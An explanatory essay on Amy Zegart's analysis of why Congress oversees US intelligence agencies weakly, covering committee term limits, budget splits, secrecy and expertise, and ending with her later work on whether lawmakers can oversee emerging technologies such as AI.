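# Amy Zegart on why Congress oversees intelligence agencies weakly, and whether it can oversee emerging technology

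## How Congress oversees intelligence agencies, and the evidence that it does so weakly

In congressional oversight, Congress monitors executive agencies through hearings, briefings, investigations, laws and budgets. These agencies include the 18 agencies and offices of the US Intelligence Community, which collect and analyze intelligence. Two of them are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Most of the community's work is secret, so the public relies on a few dozen lawmakers to check that the agencies obey the law and do their jobs well.

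Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, examined why the CIA and the FBI failed to adapt to terrorism after the Cold War in *Spying Blind* (2007). In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), she argued that Congress oversees intelligence weakly, largely for reasons of its own making. Her later work covers the new technologies that lawmakers must also understand.

### Who oversees what

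Congress barely tried to oversee the CIA during the agency's first three decades. Small subcommittees of the armed services committees were nominally responsible, but their members were mostly content not to know what the agency was doing. Senator Leverett Saltonstall admitted in 1956 that there were subjects on which he would rather not have information. Zegart counted more than 150 proposals to change this system between 1947 and 1974, all of which failed. Her count appears in *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence Activities* (2007), the record of a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing.

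Press reports broke the pattern in 1974 by disclosing that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. News of the agency's activities around elections in Chile added to the pressure. *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018), a history by the Congressional Research Service, describes how Congress responded. It first barred spending on covert action unless the president reported to Congress why the operation mattered to national security. In 1975 each chamber set up a temporary investigative committee, led by Senator Frank Church in the Senate and Representative Otis Pike in the House. These were replaced by permanent committees, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976 and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in 1977. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 1981 then required the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently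 informed", including about significant activities still in planning, illegal acts and serious failures. In a 2022 interview with the political scientist Henry Farrell, Zegart said the committees were founded to make spy agencies effective and to keep them accountable.

The two intelligence committees share oversight with other committees, including those on foreign affairs, armed services, the judiciary and homeland security. Simon (2013), citing the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell, wrote that fifteen committees besides these two oversaw at least one intelligence-related agency. Some observers think this helps, because more members learn about programs that the public cannot see. Zegart thinks it mostly lets problems go unexamined. She told the senators in 2007 that no committee seriously examined the FBI's struggling counterterrorism reforms in the late 1990s, in large part because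 the intelligence and judiciary committees each thought the reforms were the other's responsibility.

The intelligence committees are authorizing committees, which examine agencies' programs and approve them in law. A separate appropriations committee in each chamber provides the funds, working through twelve subcommittees. Most intelligence money passes through the defense subcommittees, which also handle the rest of the military budget. Zegart counts this split between authorizing and funding among the causes of weak oversight.

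Secrecy further limits who in Congress can oversee the agencies. Little more than the total intelligence budget is public. Zegart explains in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011) that only members of the intelligence committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees may see the details, and that even their own office staff may not. Members have to read the documents in a secure room, and one committee staffer guessed that fewer than half of them ever do. For the most sensitive programs, the executive branch has sometimes briefed only the "gang of eight", the party leaders of both chambers and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, who attended such briefings, told the 2007 hearing that he could not discuss them with committee colleagues or even with his own chief of staff.

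### Police patrols and fire alarms

Zegart builds on David Mayhew's argument in *The Electoral Connection* (1974) that members of Congress shape its rules and committees to serve their own reelection. If Mayhew is right, lawmakers will work hardest where voters, interest groups or local industries reward them for it. In Zegart's account, intelligence is close to the worst subject for a lawmaker seeking reelection, because it takes a long time to learn, offers little electoral benefit and carries some political risk.

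The other idea, from McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), is that Congress can find out what agencies are doing in two ways. In "police patrol" oversight, lawmakers look for problems themselves through routine hearings, reviews and inspections. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give outsiders a way to complain and then respond to the complaints. A farmer whose payment doesn't arrive, for example, will call a congressional office without being prompted. Fire alarm oversight takes less work for Congress because other people do the watching, and members can take credit for fixing the problem. So a legislature that rarely patrols may still control its agencies.

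That last point matters for Zegart's case because much of her evidence is low levels of visible activity. In a field with many alarms, a short list of hearings would be poor evidence of weak oversight. She therefore needs to show that intelligence has few alarms, and the reason she gives is secrecy. To raise an alarm, a person has to know what an agency did, care about it and be free to speak. People under secret surveillance generally don't know about it, and contractors who build spy satellites know plenty but cannot talk about it in public. Zegart told the senators in 2007 that intelligence has no public interest groups able to gather independent information or alert the public. In other fields, she told Farrell in 2020, information about agencies is everywhere, whereas in intelligence "Congress is on its own."

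This is a little too strong. Alarms do ring in intelligence. The 1974 press reports were one, and an article on the academic website E-International Relations classes the later revelations about NSA surveillance as another. But these alarms depend on leaks, which come late. President George W. Bush authorized the NSA's warrantless surveillance program in October 2001, and the public learned of it from newspapers in December 2005, a much longer delay than for a farmer's complaint. Congress therefore has to rely more on patrols in intelligence than elsewhere, so it is reasonable to ask how many it conducts.

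### What overseers and officials think of it

Before counting anything, Zegart asked people in the business what oversight is for. She interviewed more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and drew from their answers four roles that good oversight fulfills:

- ensuring that intelligence policies and activities stay within the law;
- setting strategic guidance and funding, so that resources match priorities;
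- examining current programs and improving them;
- informing the public about the part that secret agencies play in national security.

Legislators and their staff put more weight on legality, while intelligence officials cared more about oversight's public role, which they saw as a source of support. Nearly everyone thought oversight was bad and getting worse. One senior intelligence official no longer knew "what good oversight looks like", and a legislator who had served on an intelligence committee called oversight "horrible".

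The people who oversee intelligence agencies and the people they oversee have opposite reasons to complain, so their agreement is some evidence. But Zegart held many of the interviews in 2009, just after years of bitter argument over interrogation and wiretapping, which may partly explain the pessimism. The phrase "getting worse" also implies that oversight was once better, which is in slight tension with her own view that Congress has never put as much effort into intelligence as into other fields.

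The most quoted verdict on congressional oversight of intelligence and counterterrorism predates the book. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan body that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, called that oversight "dysfunctional." Its reason, quoted in Holman's PBS report *Congressional Committees Role in Overseeing Intelligence Failures*, was that the committees "lack the power, influence and sustained capability" that the work requires. The commission proposed either a joint committee of both chambers or a single committee in each with power over both authorization and money. It also wanted to abolish limits on how long members could serve on the committees. A year later it gave progress on oversight a D. The Senate adopted some of its proposals, and the House Intelligence Committee (2026) included congressional oversight in its August 2026 review of the commission's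 recommendations.

The commission's verdict carries authority, but it rests on much the same kind of evidence as Zegart's interviews. The commissioners talked to many members of Congress from both parties and their staff, and found widespread dissatisfaction. People in Washington also complain about oversight in other fields, so neither source can settle whether oversight of intelligence is weaker, and Zegart needed a comparison.

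### Counting hearings and bills

Zegart used the daily digest of the *Congressional Record* to count the hearings held by fifteen committees, seven in the Senate and eight in the House, in 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005. The comparison group included committees on foreign relations, commerce, taxation, education and transport. The intelligence committees ranked at the bottom in every year except one. In 2005, House Intelligence held 23 hearings, including closed sessions, while Energy and Commerce held 77, Oversight and Government Reform 91 and Foreign Affairs 104.

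Zegart compared the number of bills that four Senate committees considered from 1985 to 2005. The Intelligence Committee considered an average of six a year, while Foreign Relations considered 118, Banking 161 and Commerce 241.

Zegart and Julie Quinn also ran a broader test, using several new datasets to apply the police-patrol and fire-alarm models to a range of policy areas. In her 2011 summary of the book for the Hoover Institution, Zegart reported that Congress oversaw intelligence far less than other areas, and that she and Quinn attributed this to electoral incentives.

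The hearing counts are the better half of this evidence. They had to include closed sessions, because the public record alone would badly mislead. The Senate committee held one public hearing in 2012, its fewest in at least 25 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy. A congressional official replied that most of the committee's public hearings were confirmation hearings and that there were no nominees in 2012. That count is almost no evidence of how much the committee did in closed sessions.

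The bill counts deserve less weight. Senate Commerce has a broad jurisdiction, from aviation to fisheries, while the intelligence committees do much of their legislating in one annual act that authorizes the agencies' activities. The forty-to-one ratio with Commerce probably reflects how much legislation each field produces more than how closely Congress watches the agencies. Jurisdiction also affects the hearing counts, though less, since Foreign Affairs can hold hearings about any part of the world.

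The best-known figures also come from 2005, when intelligence oversight was unusually weak. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the Congress of 2005–2006 was the first since the mid-1970s to pass no intelligence authorization act. In 2007 Rockefeller, by then chairman of the Senate committee, said that it had held over 60 oversight hearings and meetings between January and mid-November. He was defending his own record, and his total is hard to compare with Zegart's because it includes "meetings", but it suggests that effort can rise quickly under a determined chairman. Zegart's result does not depend on 2005 alone, because the rankings were also low in her other sample years.

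Zegart's published totals don't separate oversight hearings from other hearings, as some scholars' counts do. According to MacDonald (2023), Joel Aberbach counted only the days that committees spent on non-legislative hearings, and a later study by McGrath separated oversight hearings from the rest. Separating them could strengthen or weaken Zegart's evidence. A committee that handles few bills presumably devotes a larger share of its hearings to oversight, in which case the true gap is smaller than 23 against 104.

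Zegart acknowledges a bigger omission. Congressional staff constantly phone and email the agencies, and no dataset captures these contacts. Officials also drop plans because they can imagine having to defend them later, which some call "the threat of the green felt table", after the witness table in a hearing room. When this deterrence works, it leaves no trace, so from outside it looks like no oversight. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive branch as a whole much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Her finding is not specific to intelligence, but it is a reason not to treat hearings and bills as the whole of congressional oversight.

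The numbers also don't measure quality. Kenneth Anderson (2011), who reviewed *Eyes on Spies* favorably for the national security site Lawfare, pointed out that bad oversight produces hearings and bills too. His defense of the counts is modest, and I think it claims about as much as they can support: good oversight needs some minimum of attention, and a comparison across committees is a fair indicator of attention.

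Zegart cites the Department of Homeland Security as a case of oversight done badly, although by volume it must have been among the most closely watched departments in Washington. In 2009 it gave Congress 2,058 briefings and sent 232 witnesses to 166 hearings, and its staff spent the equivalent of 66 years of work answering lawmakers' questions. Two years earlier it had been answering to 86 committees and subcommittees. Zegart says its officials wrote reports that no one read, and Representative Peter King, who chaired the House committee responsible for the department, called the burden "disgraceful".

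In a 2016 Brookings paper, Bendix and Quirk judged the quality of oversight in one area by examining declassified documents and five years of hearings and debates on the PATRIOT Act, the 2001 law that widened the government's surveillance powers. They blamed the executive branch for ignoring legal limits, but they also found that Congress had "failed to conduct serious oversight of intelligence agencies" and had overlooked violations of the law.

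## Zegart's explanation: Congress denies itself expertise and budget power

Zegart attributes the low level of oversight activity to the intelligence committees' lack of knowledge about the agencies and lack of control over their money. She argues that Congress itself denied the committees both.

Knowledge matters because most oversight consists of asking questions, and officials can evade a vague one. Mieke Eoyang, a former House Intelligence Committee staffer, called oversight "a game of 20 questions" in the R Street Institute's *Spooks on the Hill*. Officials would tell a member that they had not done something "under that authority", which left open whether they had done it under another.

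### What members know when they arrive

Members of Congress can arrive with expertise, gain it on a committee or rely on their staff for it. Few arrive with any in intelligence. Zegart found that only two of the 535 members of the 111th Congress (2009–2010) had ever worked in an intelligence agency. By contrast, typically a third or more of the members of the armed services committees have military experience. A committee staffer told her that veterans may not be experts on current issues, but they at least know the rank structure and can start asking questions, which then get sharper. Newcomers to the intelligence committees lack that kind of background. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight years on the committee.

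Stanford News' *Inside the secret world of U.S. intelligence with Stanford scholar Amy Zegart* gives an example from Leon Panetta's 2009 confirmation hearing for CIA director before the Senate committee. Zegart noticed that senators based questions on plots from *24*, a television drama about a counterterrorism agent. Senators sometimes borrow a familiar plot just to make a point on camera, so the career figures are better evidence.

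Still, most members learn a subject because their voters need them to, not through an earlier career. James Harlan and Tom Harkin belonged to different parties and served in different centuries, but both represented Iowa, so they had to know farming and sat on the Agriculture Committee. Farmers live close together and organize well. They give their representatives free information and reward the ones who use it.

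Zegart argues that the people who care about intelligence are spread across the country rather than concentrated in one state. Most voters care more about domestic issues, and in the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections they ranked foreign policy last among the issues that mattered to them. Of the 25,189 interest groups listed in a 2008 directory, 1,101 (about 4%) dealt with foreign policy of any kind. A defense contractor can campaign openly for a fighter plane, but a satellite maker has to lobby behind closed doors, and representatives with a satellite plant in their district can say little about it to voters.

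The claim about weak interest groups needs some qualification. *Has Political Spending Defanged Intel Watchdogs in Congress*, from the Project On Government Oversight, reports that the top intelligence contractors gave members of the two committees about $3.7 million, nearly $800,000 of it from Lockheed Martin. The two largest recipients, Representative Dutch Ruppersberger and Senator Barbara Mikulski, both represented Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. Maryland comes about as close as any state to having the stake in intelligence that Iowa has in farming. But these companies also do a lot of ordinary defense work, and Mikulski also chaired the Appropriations Committee, so some of the money probably had little to do with intelligence. Contractors also want Congress to fund their programs, and their donations give a member no reason to ask whether a program works.

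### Term limits

Nearly all congressional committees let members stay as long as they like, so their knowledge grows with their seniority. Only five of the 52 committees in the 111th Congress had term limits: House Intelligence, the two budget committees and the two ethics committees. The House has limited intelligence members to four terms, or eight years, since 1977, though it later exempted the chair and the senior minority member. The Senate also had a limit for its intelligence members until 2005. A chamber can change these internal rules without passing a law. The House limit was still in force in late 2022, when Zegart complained to Farrell that members have to leave just as they learn the acronyms of all 18 agencies.

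To measure the effect, Zegart worked out what share of each committee's members served ten years or more between 1975 and 2008.

| Committee | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Banking | 31% | 23% |
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |

The gap is large, but few members can reach ten years' service under an eight-year limit. Her finding that most members of the House Intelligence Committee served four years or less is more informative. They left after at most half the time the rules allowed, so the limit cannot have forced them out. This fits her view that the post is unrewarding, and it means that abolishing the limit would keep fewer experienced members than the table suggests.

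Supporters of term limits say the limits prevent capture, in which overseers who spend years with an agency come to share its point of view. Anderson says the reformers of the 1970s had this aim, and they had good reason to worry. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019) describes the earlier system as a set of "relaxed old-boy understandings" between CIA directors and senior senators such as Richard Russell.

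Zegart doubts that fear of capture explains why term limits have lasted. Congress never applied the same reasoning to the armed services committees, whose members presumably face similar pressures. Several nonpartisan studies also recommended dropping the limits, including a 1996 report by the House Intelligence Committee's own staff. She argues that the limits have lasted because they suit members. Former CIA director Michael Hayden told her that nobody on an intelligence committee ever gets a bridge built or a road paved, and called the work "an act of patriotism." With term limits, every member eventually moves on and can join a committee that does more for voters at home.

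Anderson adds that members get little credit for good work on the committee and plenty of blame when things go wrong. A member who asks sharp questions about a program in a closed session cannot tell anyone. If the program later becomes a scandal, people will ask what that member heard and when, as reporters asked Nancy Pelosi about her briefings on waterboarding.

As evidence that the intelligence committees have lost their appeal, Zegart tracked how many of their members were "movers and shakers", meaning party leaders, senior members of standing committees and anyone on a few powerful committees such as Appropriations. On Senate Intelligence, their share fell from 73% in 1987 to 33% in 2007. But 1987 was a peak, and the 2007 share was close to the 35% recorded in 1977. The House figures support her better, since the share there stayed between 44% and 47% from the late 1970s to 1997 and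 then dropped to 25% in 2007.

Her account of why term limits persist is the least convincing part of the argument. Members can usually leave a committee without a rule that also forces out colleagues who want to stay. Senators also gave up their limit in 2005, although intelligence work helped them win reelection no more than it helped House members. Congress probably adopted the limits because it feared capture, and the lack of electoral reward may explain why so few House members have fought them.

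### Staff and auditors

Committee members who know little about intelligence can hire staff who know more, but the Senate Intelligence Committee's full-time staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007. Over the same period, the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee grew by 59%, and that of the Banking Committee stayed about the same. The House Intelligence Committee added staff but had fewer than the House armed services and banking committees. Meanwhile, the intelligence budget had doubled in about ten years.

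These totals don't measure what the staff know, and many know a lot. Johnson and Wieder (2017), reporters for the newspaper company McClatchy, found that at least a third of the two committees' professional staff had worked for the agencies they now oversaw. So the committees have more inside knowledge than the members' careers suggest. The drawback is, again, the risk of capture. In the R Street Institute copy of the story, Eoyang told the reporters she worried about staff who had favorite programs and contractors, and about those who later went back to work for an agency. Term limits may make this worse, because new members depend more on their staff.

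Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates how well federal agencies work. When Zegart wrote, the CIA and many other intelligence agencies had been off limits to the GAO for more than forty years, at the insistence of the agencies and the Justice Department. About 1,000 GAO employees held top secret clearances, but only 73 had the further clearance needed for the most sensitive intelligence. Several bills to give the GAO more authority failed after 2001. The 2010 intelligence authorization bill let the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the Intelligence Community, decide the GAO's role. Zegart thought this made audits possible but unlikely.

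The GAO's exclusion is only partly self-inflicted. The executive branch demanded it, and Congress could have overruled the executive branch by law but didn't.

### Going around the committees

Even an expert committee needs leverage over an agency, which usually comes from control of its budget. The intelligence committees, like other authorizing committees, can only recommend cuts. Zegart argues that this limit does more damage in intelligence because the budget is secret.

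When spending is public, an agency that asks the appropriators to restore its funding will probably get caught. The authorizers can read the spending bill, complain about it in public and propose amendments. One staffer gave Zegart the example of John McCain, then the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, who could attack an item in the defense bill on the Senate floor.

An intelligence committee may study a program for months and vote to cut it. Agency officials then quietly ask the defense appropriations subcommittee, which has had far less time to look at the program, to restore the money. Zegart described this tactic to Farrell in 2022 as "If mom says no, go to dad." If the appropriators agree, the intelligence committee may not find out in time. Its members can hardly explain their objection in public, and their last resort is to hold up the entire defense spending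 bill, which the staffer thought nobody would do.

Lee Hamilton, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, told senators in 2007 that agencies had "frequently, continually bypassed" him. Tim Roemer, another former member, told them that officials got around months or years of the committee's work by going to "two or three people" on the Appropriations Committee.

The appropriators are also very busy. For fiscal year 2010, the Senate defense subcommittee had $636.3 billion to allocate, with 19 senators and seven professional staff. Zegart divided the money by the people:

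- $636.3 billion ÷ 19 senators = $33.5 billion per senator
- $636.3 billion ÷ 7 staff = $90.9 billion per staff member

The next highest figure per senator, on the subcommittee for labor, health and education, was $11.7 billion. The median staff member on an appropriations subcommittee handled about $25 billion. Intelligence made up less than a tenth of the defense budget, so if the seven staff had divided their time in proportion to the money, intelligence would have received less than one person's time. Senator Kit Bond, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the subcommittee usually got through the whole intelligence bill in "about twenty minutes."

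Budget size is a crude measure of workload, since a large military payroll may take less effort to review than one troubled satellite. Defense also looks less unusual per staff member than per senator, because each staff member on the labor, health and education subcommittee handled $81.6 billion. But those staff can draw on published budgets and many outside experts.

The problem is old. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013) quotes a budget staffer from about twenty years earlier, who counted perhaps a dozen full-time budget staff working on intelligence across both chambers' authorizing and appropriations committees. The staffer said they concentrated on new projects and left most continuing programs unexamined.

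In 2004, the public got a rare look at a budget fight. Senator Rockefeller, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on the Senate floor that he strongly objected to a secret program, which he called wasteful and dangerous to national security. His committee had voted twice to end the program, with support from both parties, but the appropriations committees had overruled the committee both times. The *New York Times* reported that the program was a spy satellite that could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather, and that its cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion.

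A committee staffer told Zegart in 2009 that this was not an isolated case and that the Senate had objected to three satellite programs in five years. Two had ended by then, after being funded "longer than they should have been", and the committee still opposed the third. So the intelligence committees can sometimes win, but slowly and at great expense. These accounts come from the authorizers' side, and because the details are still secret, outsiders cannot check whether the appropriators had good reasons to keep funding the satellites.

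### Why Congress kept the budget split

Before September 2001, the Hart-Rudman Commission, a panel on national security, recommended that the intelligence committees also get power over appropriations. The 9/11 Commission later recommended the same. By 2011 only one such measure had come to a vote in either chamber, and the Senate defeated it 73–24. Every member of the Appropriations Committee voted no except Mike DeWine, who also sat on the Intelligence Committee and so would have kept a share of the power over appropriations.

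Zegart interprets the vote as an attempt to protect turf. Appropriators are among the most influential members of Congress, and many use that influence to help their districts. The political scientist E. Scott Adler studied appropriations subcommittees from 1959 to 1998 and found that half were filled with members whose districts stood to gain unusually large amounts.

The appropriators' interest in protecting their power explains their own votes, but not the full result. The Appropriations Committee had only about thirty members, so more than forty of the votes against the proposal must have come from other senators. Some may have wanted to stay on good terms with the appropriators who fund projects in their states. Others may have opposed giving one secretive committee power over both programs and money.

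Congress tried weaker substitutes. In 2007 the House set up a panel, which included some Intelligence Committee members, to advise on intelligence spending, but its recommendations were not binding and the House dropped it after four years. The House then let three appropriators sit in on Intelligence Committee hearings and briefings. In 2004 the Senate created an intelligence appropriations subcommittee, but it had never met by the time Zegart wrote.

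### Three reforms and a prediction

Zegart recommended three changes, all of them old ideas:

- abolish term limits on the House Intelligence Committee;
- give both intelligence committees power over the intelligence budget;
- strengthen the committees' staff.

Zegart did not think more openness from the executive branch would be enough. She imagined a world without secrecy, in which Congress received full and immediate briefings on everything. She expected little improvement, because members would still not know what to ask and agencies could still ignore a committee that had no power over their budgets. But without secrecy, reporters, companies and advocacy groups could also study the agencies and supply Congress with questions, as they do in other fields. Her example works better as an argument about fuller secret briefings, which would leave the public as uninformed as before.

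She also warned readers not to expect her reforms soon. She argued that the incentives that produced the weaknesses would also preserve them, and that a change of president or party would make little difference. In 2020 she told Farrell, "Real reform is unlikely." She had mostly been right up to then. The think tank CNAS (2019) found that the way the two committees worked had changed little since Congress created them.

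The prediction is slightly at odds with the reforms. Anderson pointed out that members would have the same reasons to neglect intelligence even if Congress adopted all three. Longer service helps only if members want to stay, and most House members had been leaving well before they had to. Budget power does not depend on members' enthusiasm in the same way, because an agency has to pay attention to anyone who can cut its funding.

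### The argument in 2022

Zegart returned to the subject in *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022). When Farrell asked about the book's account of oversight, she named three problems: information, incentives and institutions. The executive branch knows far more than Congress about its own secret activities, voters give lawmakers little reason to learn more, and Congress's rules limit its expertise and its control of the budget. This is largely her argument from 2011, but she now puts the executive branch's information advantage first, while the earlier essay stressed the damage Congress does to itself.

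In a Hoover Institution interview the same year, Zegart said if the House did one thing immediately, it should end term limits on its intelligence committee. She also said Congress wouldn't start caring about intelligence until voters did. Some oversight had shifted to inspectors general, officials who investigate wrongdoing inside agencies and answer to Congress. Zegart found them useful, but agreed with her interviewer that they get involved only after something has gone wrong.

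In the same interview, she said her research for the book had shown that Congress has more experts on powdered milk than on intelligence. She explained that many members represent dairy districts and have to learn the business to win reelection. She gave no figure for either group of experts.

According to Stanford News' *Collaboration with national security expert leads to noteworthy findings*, Tien Vo, a Stanford student doing research for Zegart's next book, searched congressional records and found that 10 of the 535 members had some experience with US intelligence agencies. Only one, Representative Will Hurd of Texas, had worked for the CIA. Zegart found two in 2009, but "some experience" is a looser test than having worked in an agency, so the real increase may be smaller.

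Vo's figure doesn't settle the comparison with powdered milk, because it covers what members did before they came to Congress, and the dairy experts in Zegart's explanation learned their subject in office. By that standard, a representative who had spent six years on the House Intelligence Committee would also be an expert, but Vo's figure wouldn't count them.

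## Her later argument: lawmakers lack the knowledge to oversee new technology

By 2018 Zegart was extending her complaint about missing expertise to technology as a whole. In an Atlantic article that year, *The Divide Between Silicon Valley and Washington Is a National-Security Threat*, she and Kevin Childs, an Air Force officer, counted 222 lawyers and eight engineers in Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, had 17 lawyers among its 25 members and one engineer, the only one in the Senate.

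Zegart and Childs found ignorance among both engineers and lawmakers. Young engineers, they wrote, could earn a computer science degree from an elite university without taking a cybersecurity course. But they thought the lawmakers' ignorance mattered more than it used to, because technology now moves faster. Policy had always trailed invention, but the delay was manageable with the telegraph, the car and nuclear fission. Digital technologies spread quickly over the internet, and their effects on society are hard to imagine and even harder to contain.

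Nuclear fission is an odd item on that list because it was not easy to understand. Congress coped with it partly by creating a specialist body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, in 1946, and this reorganization may be why the delay was manageable.

### The Zuckerberg hearings

The article's main example is a pair of hearings in April 2018, at which members of Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how the company could keep going if its users didn't pay. "Senator, we run ads," Zuckerberg replied. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether Twitter and Facebook were the same. Zegart and Childs thought even Brian Schatz, a senator with a reputation for understanding technology, seemed unable to tell social media, email and encrypted texts apart.

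A single question is weak evidence of what a senator knows, as with the plots from *24*. Hatch and Graham were both lawyers, and lawyers often ask witnesses questions they already know the answers to. A 2019 essay in Cato Unbound looked again at the Zuckerberg hearings and similar testimony by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and suggested that more technical expertise might do little to change what Congress does.

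The hearings also embarrassed Facebook. Zuckerberg admitted that the company had focused on the good its products could do and hadn't done enough to prevent harm. Facebook employed thousands of engineers, so people who know how a product works evidently don't always foresee how others will misuse it.

Although Zegart and Childs criticized Congress, they directed most of their proposals at the Pentagon. They wanted it to change how it recruits engineers and to take 50 top engineering graduates a year as fellows, who would work for senior defense leaders rather than congressional committees. They asked Congress only to hold hearings and put the best proposals into the annual defense bill.

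### How many engineers Congress has

Zegart's count of engineers in Congress has varied. Shortly before *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* came out in 2022, she told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point (CTC) that she had counted "something like two dozen" engineers and more than 200 lawyers. In a Hoover Institution discussion in March 2025, she spoke of "a handful of engineers".

The counts of engineers in Congress probably differ because they define engineers differently; Congress almost certainly didn't triple its engineers and then lose most of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) uses the occupations members declare and lists ten engineers, nine in the House and one in the Senate. The House Library's *Engineers in the United States House of Representatives* (2025) includes any member with an engineering degree, and its alphabetical list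 has twelve names by the letter M. Some members of an earlier Congress started out as engineers but changed careers before running for office, according to IEEE-USA InSight.

Counting lawyers by degree or by occupation gives similar totals, because nearly all members with law degrees have also practiced law. The Congressional Research Service found that 140 House members and 47 senators had law degrees, or 187 of 541 members and delegates. That is fewer than the 222 lawyers in 2018, but still almost nineteen for every member who is an engineer by occupation.

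Whether ten is too few depends on the comparison. Keeney (2025), in *Blueprint for Success in Congress*, an article in an engineering trade magazine, counted nine engineers in Congress, or 1.7% of members, while engineers made up only 0.5% of the US population. Engineers are overrepresented by that standard. But to do oversight well, Congress needs enough people on the right committees who can tell a good answer from an evasive one, whether or not its membership mirrors the workforce.

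Counting engineers is also a poor way to measure knowledge of AI. Someone who designed bridges thirty years ago may know less about AI than the five software executives whom the Congressional Research Service lists separately. The figures will change again in January 2027, since engineers and scientists were among the winners in November (Haupt, 2026, *Meet the Doctors and Scientists Who Won in the Midterms*).

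### What she asks of agencies, companies and Congress

In February 2023 the House Intelligence Committee invited Zegart to a hearing on reforming the Intelligence Community. Zegart (2023), in *Opening Statement for the Record*, told the members that emerging technologies confront the agencies with "five mores":

- more threats, because cyberspace lets anyone attack from anywhere;
- more speed, because presidents who once had days to weigh intelligence may now have minutes;
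- more data than analysts can read (one soldier in the Middle East counted 10,000 classified emails in 120 days);
- more customers, including voters and technology executives who have no security clearance;
- more competitors, because private groups can now collect and analyze intelligence themselves.

She also argued that companies are now more likely than government agencies to make technological breakthroughs. Agencies developed GPS and the internet, and companies commercialized them later. Today the companies making breakthroughs have foreign investors and customers all over the world, and the agencies struggle to adopt the results.

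Both of her main proposals concerned the intelligence agencies. She wanted them to recruit scientists and engineers faster and with less bureaucracy, and to let these experts move in and out of government. She also wanted a new agency for open-source intelligence, which draws on public material such as social media and commercial satellite images. She argued that secret agencies will always value secrets more than public material.

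Zegart called the committee's oversight "crucial" but proposed no change to Congress's own rules. The hearing was about the agencies, which partly explains the omission, but she had criticized this same committee's term limits to Farrell months earlier. An open-source agency would also be the nineteenth that members had to learn about within the eight years they could serve.

The new agency might help lawmakers check what intelligence agencies report about other countries. In 2020 private analysts showed that what Iran called a damaged industrial shed was a nuclear centrifuge facility. Lawmakers can compare public findings like this one with the agencies' reports, but can't use them to learn how the agencies themselves behave.

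Zegart has tried to educate Congress more directly. She co-chairs the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a joint project of the Hoover Institution and Stanford's engineering school. Its 2025 report is a primer on ten technologies, including AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. She took it to Capitol Hill with Condoleezza Rice, Hoover's director and a former secretary of state, and several Stanford engineers. In the Hoover discussion that March, she said lawmakers kept asking what the visitors wanted and seemed surprised that they wanted to help.

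She was also less critical of Congress than in 2018. She said some members understood emerging technologies very well and many were learning. She named Senators Young, Rounds and Booker as part of a small bipartisan group that took a close interest.

The review's strength is its access to people who build the technology, but that is also a possible weakness, because Congress has to oversee their industry. Zegart advertises Stanford's "deep" ties to inventors, investors and executives, so lawmakers would be wise to learn from others too. She told CTC that a fight over the debt ceiling derailed a separate Stanford boot camp on technology for members.

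The same Hoover discussion shows that Zegart doesn't blame every failure of oversight on ignorance. Days earlier, the public had learned that senior officials had used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss an upcoming strike on Yemen in a group that mistakenly included a journalist. Any member of Congress could have understood the case, but Zegart said that a congressional investigation would be "a political circus" and that the review was best done inside the administration.

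In October 2026 Zegart discussed AI companies on a Stanford podcast. According to *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026), the conversation covered why the most capable ("frontier") AI models need independent testing. It also covered what a hack that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, shows about concentrated corporate power.

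Testing could narrow the expertise gap, because lawmakers who can't examine a model themselves could rely on testers who have. But the testers would need to be independent of the White House as well as the companies. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the government's AI testing center, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to a White House office.

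### Whether the 2011 explanation fits AI

Zegart's 2011 explanation was about spy agencies, and the comparison with AI that follows is not hers. Her explanation applies fairly well to the AI that intelligence agencies use in secret, but poorly to the AI that companies sell to the public.

Most of the electoral barriers she described are missing for commercial AI. Many voters are uneasy about AI, and politicians have noticed. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills on it in a single year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The industry is concentrated around Silicon Valley, much as farming is in Iowa, and it lobbies heavily. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in one year, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, though Meta and Google also lobby on many issues besides AI.

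Members of Congress have also responded. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft law on frontier models of nearly 270 pages. After the Hugging Face hack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing AI systems to another major bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In July, former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

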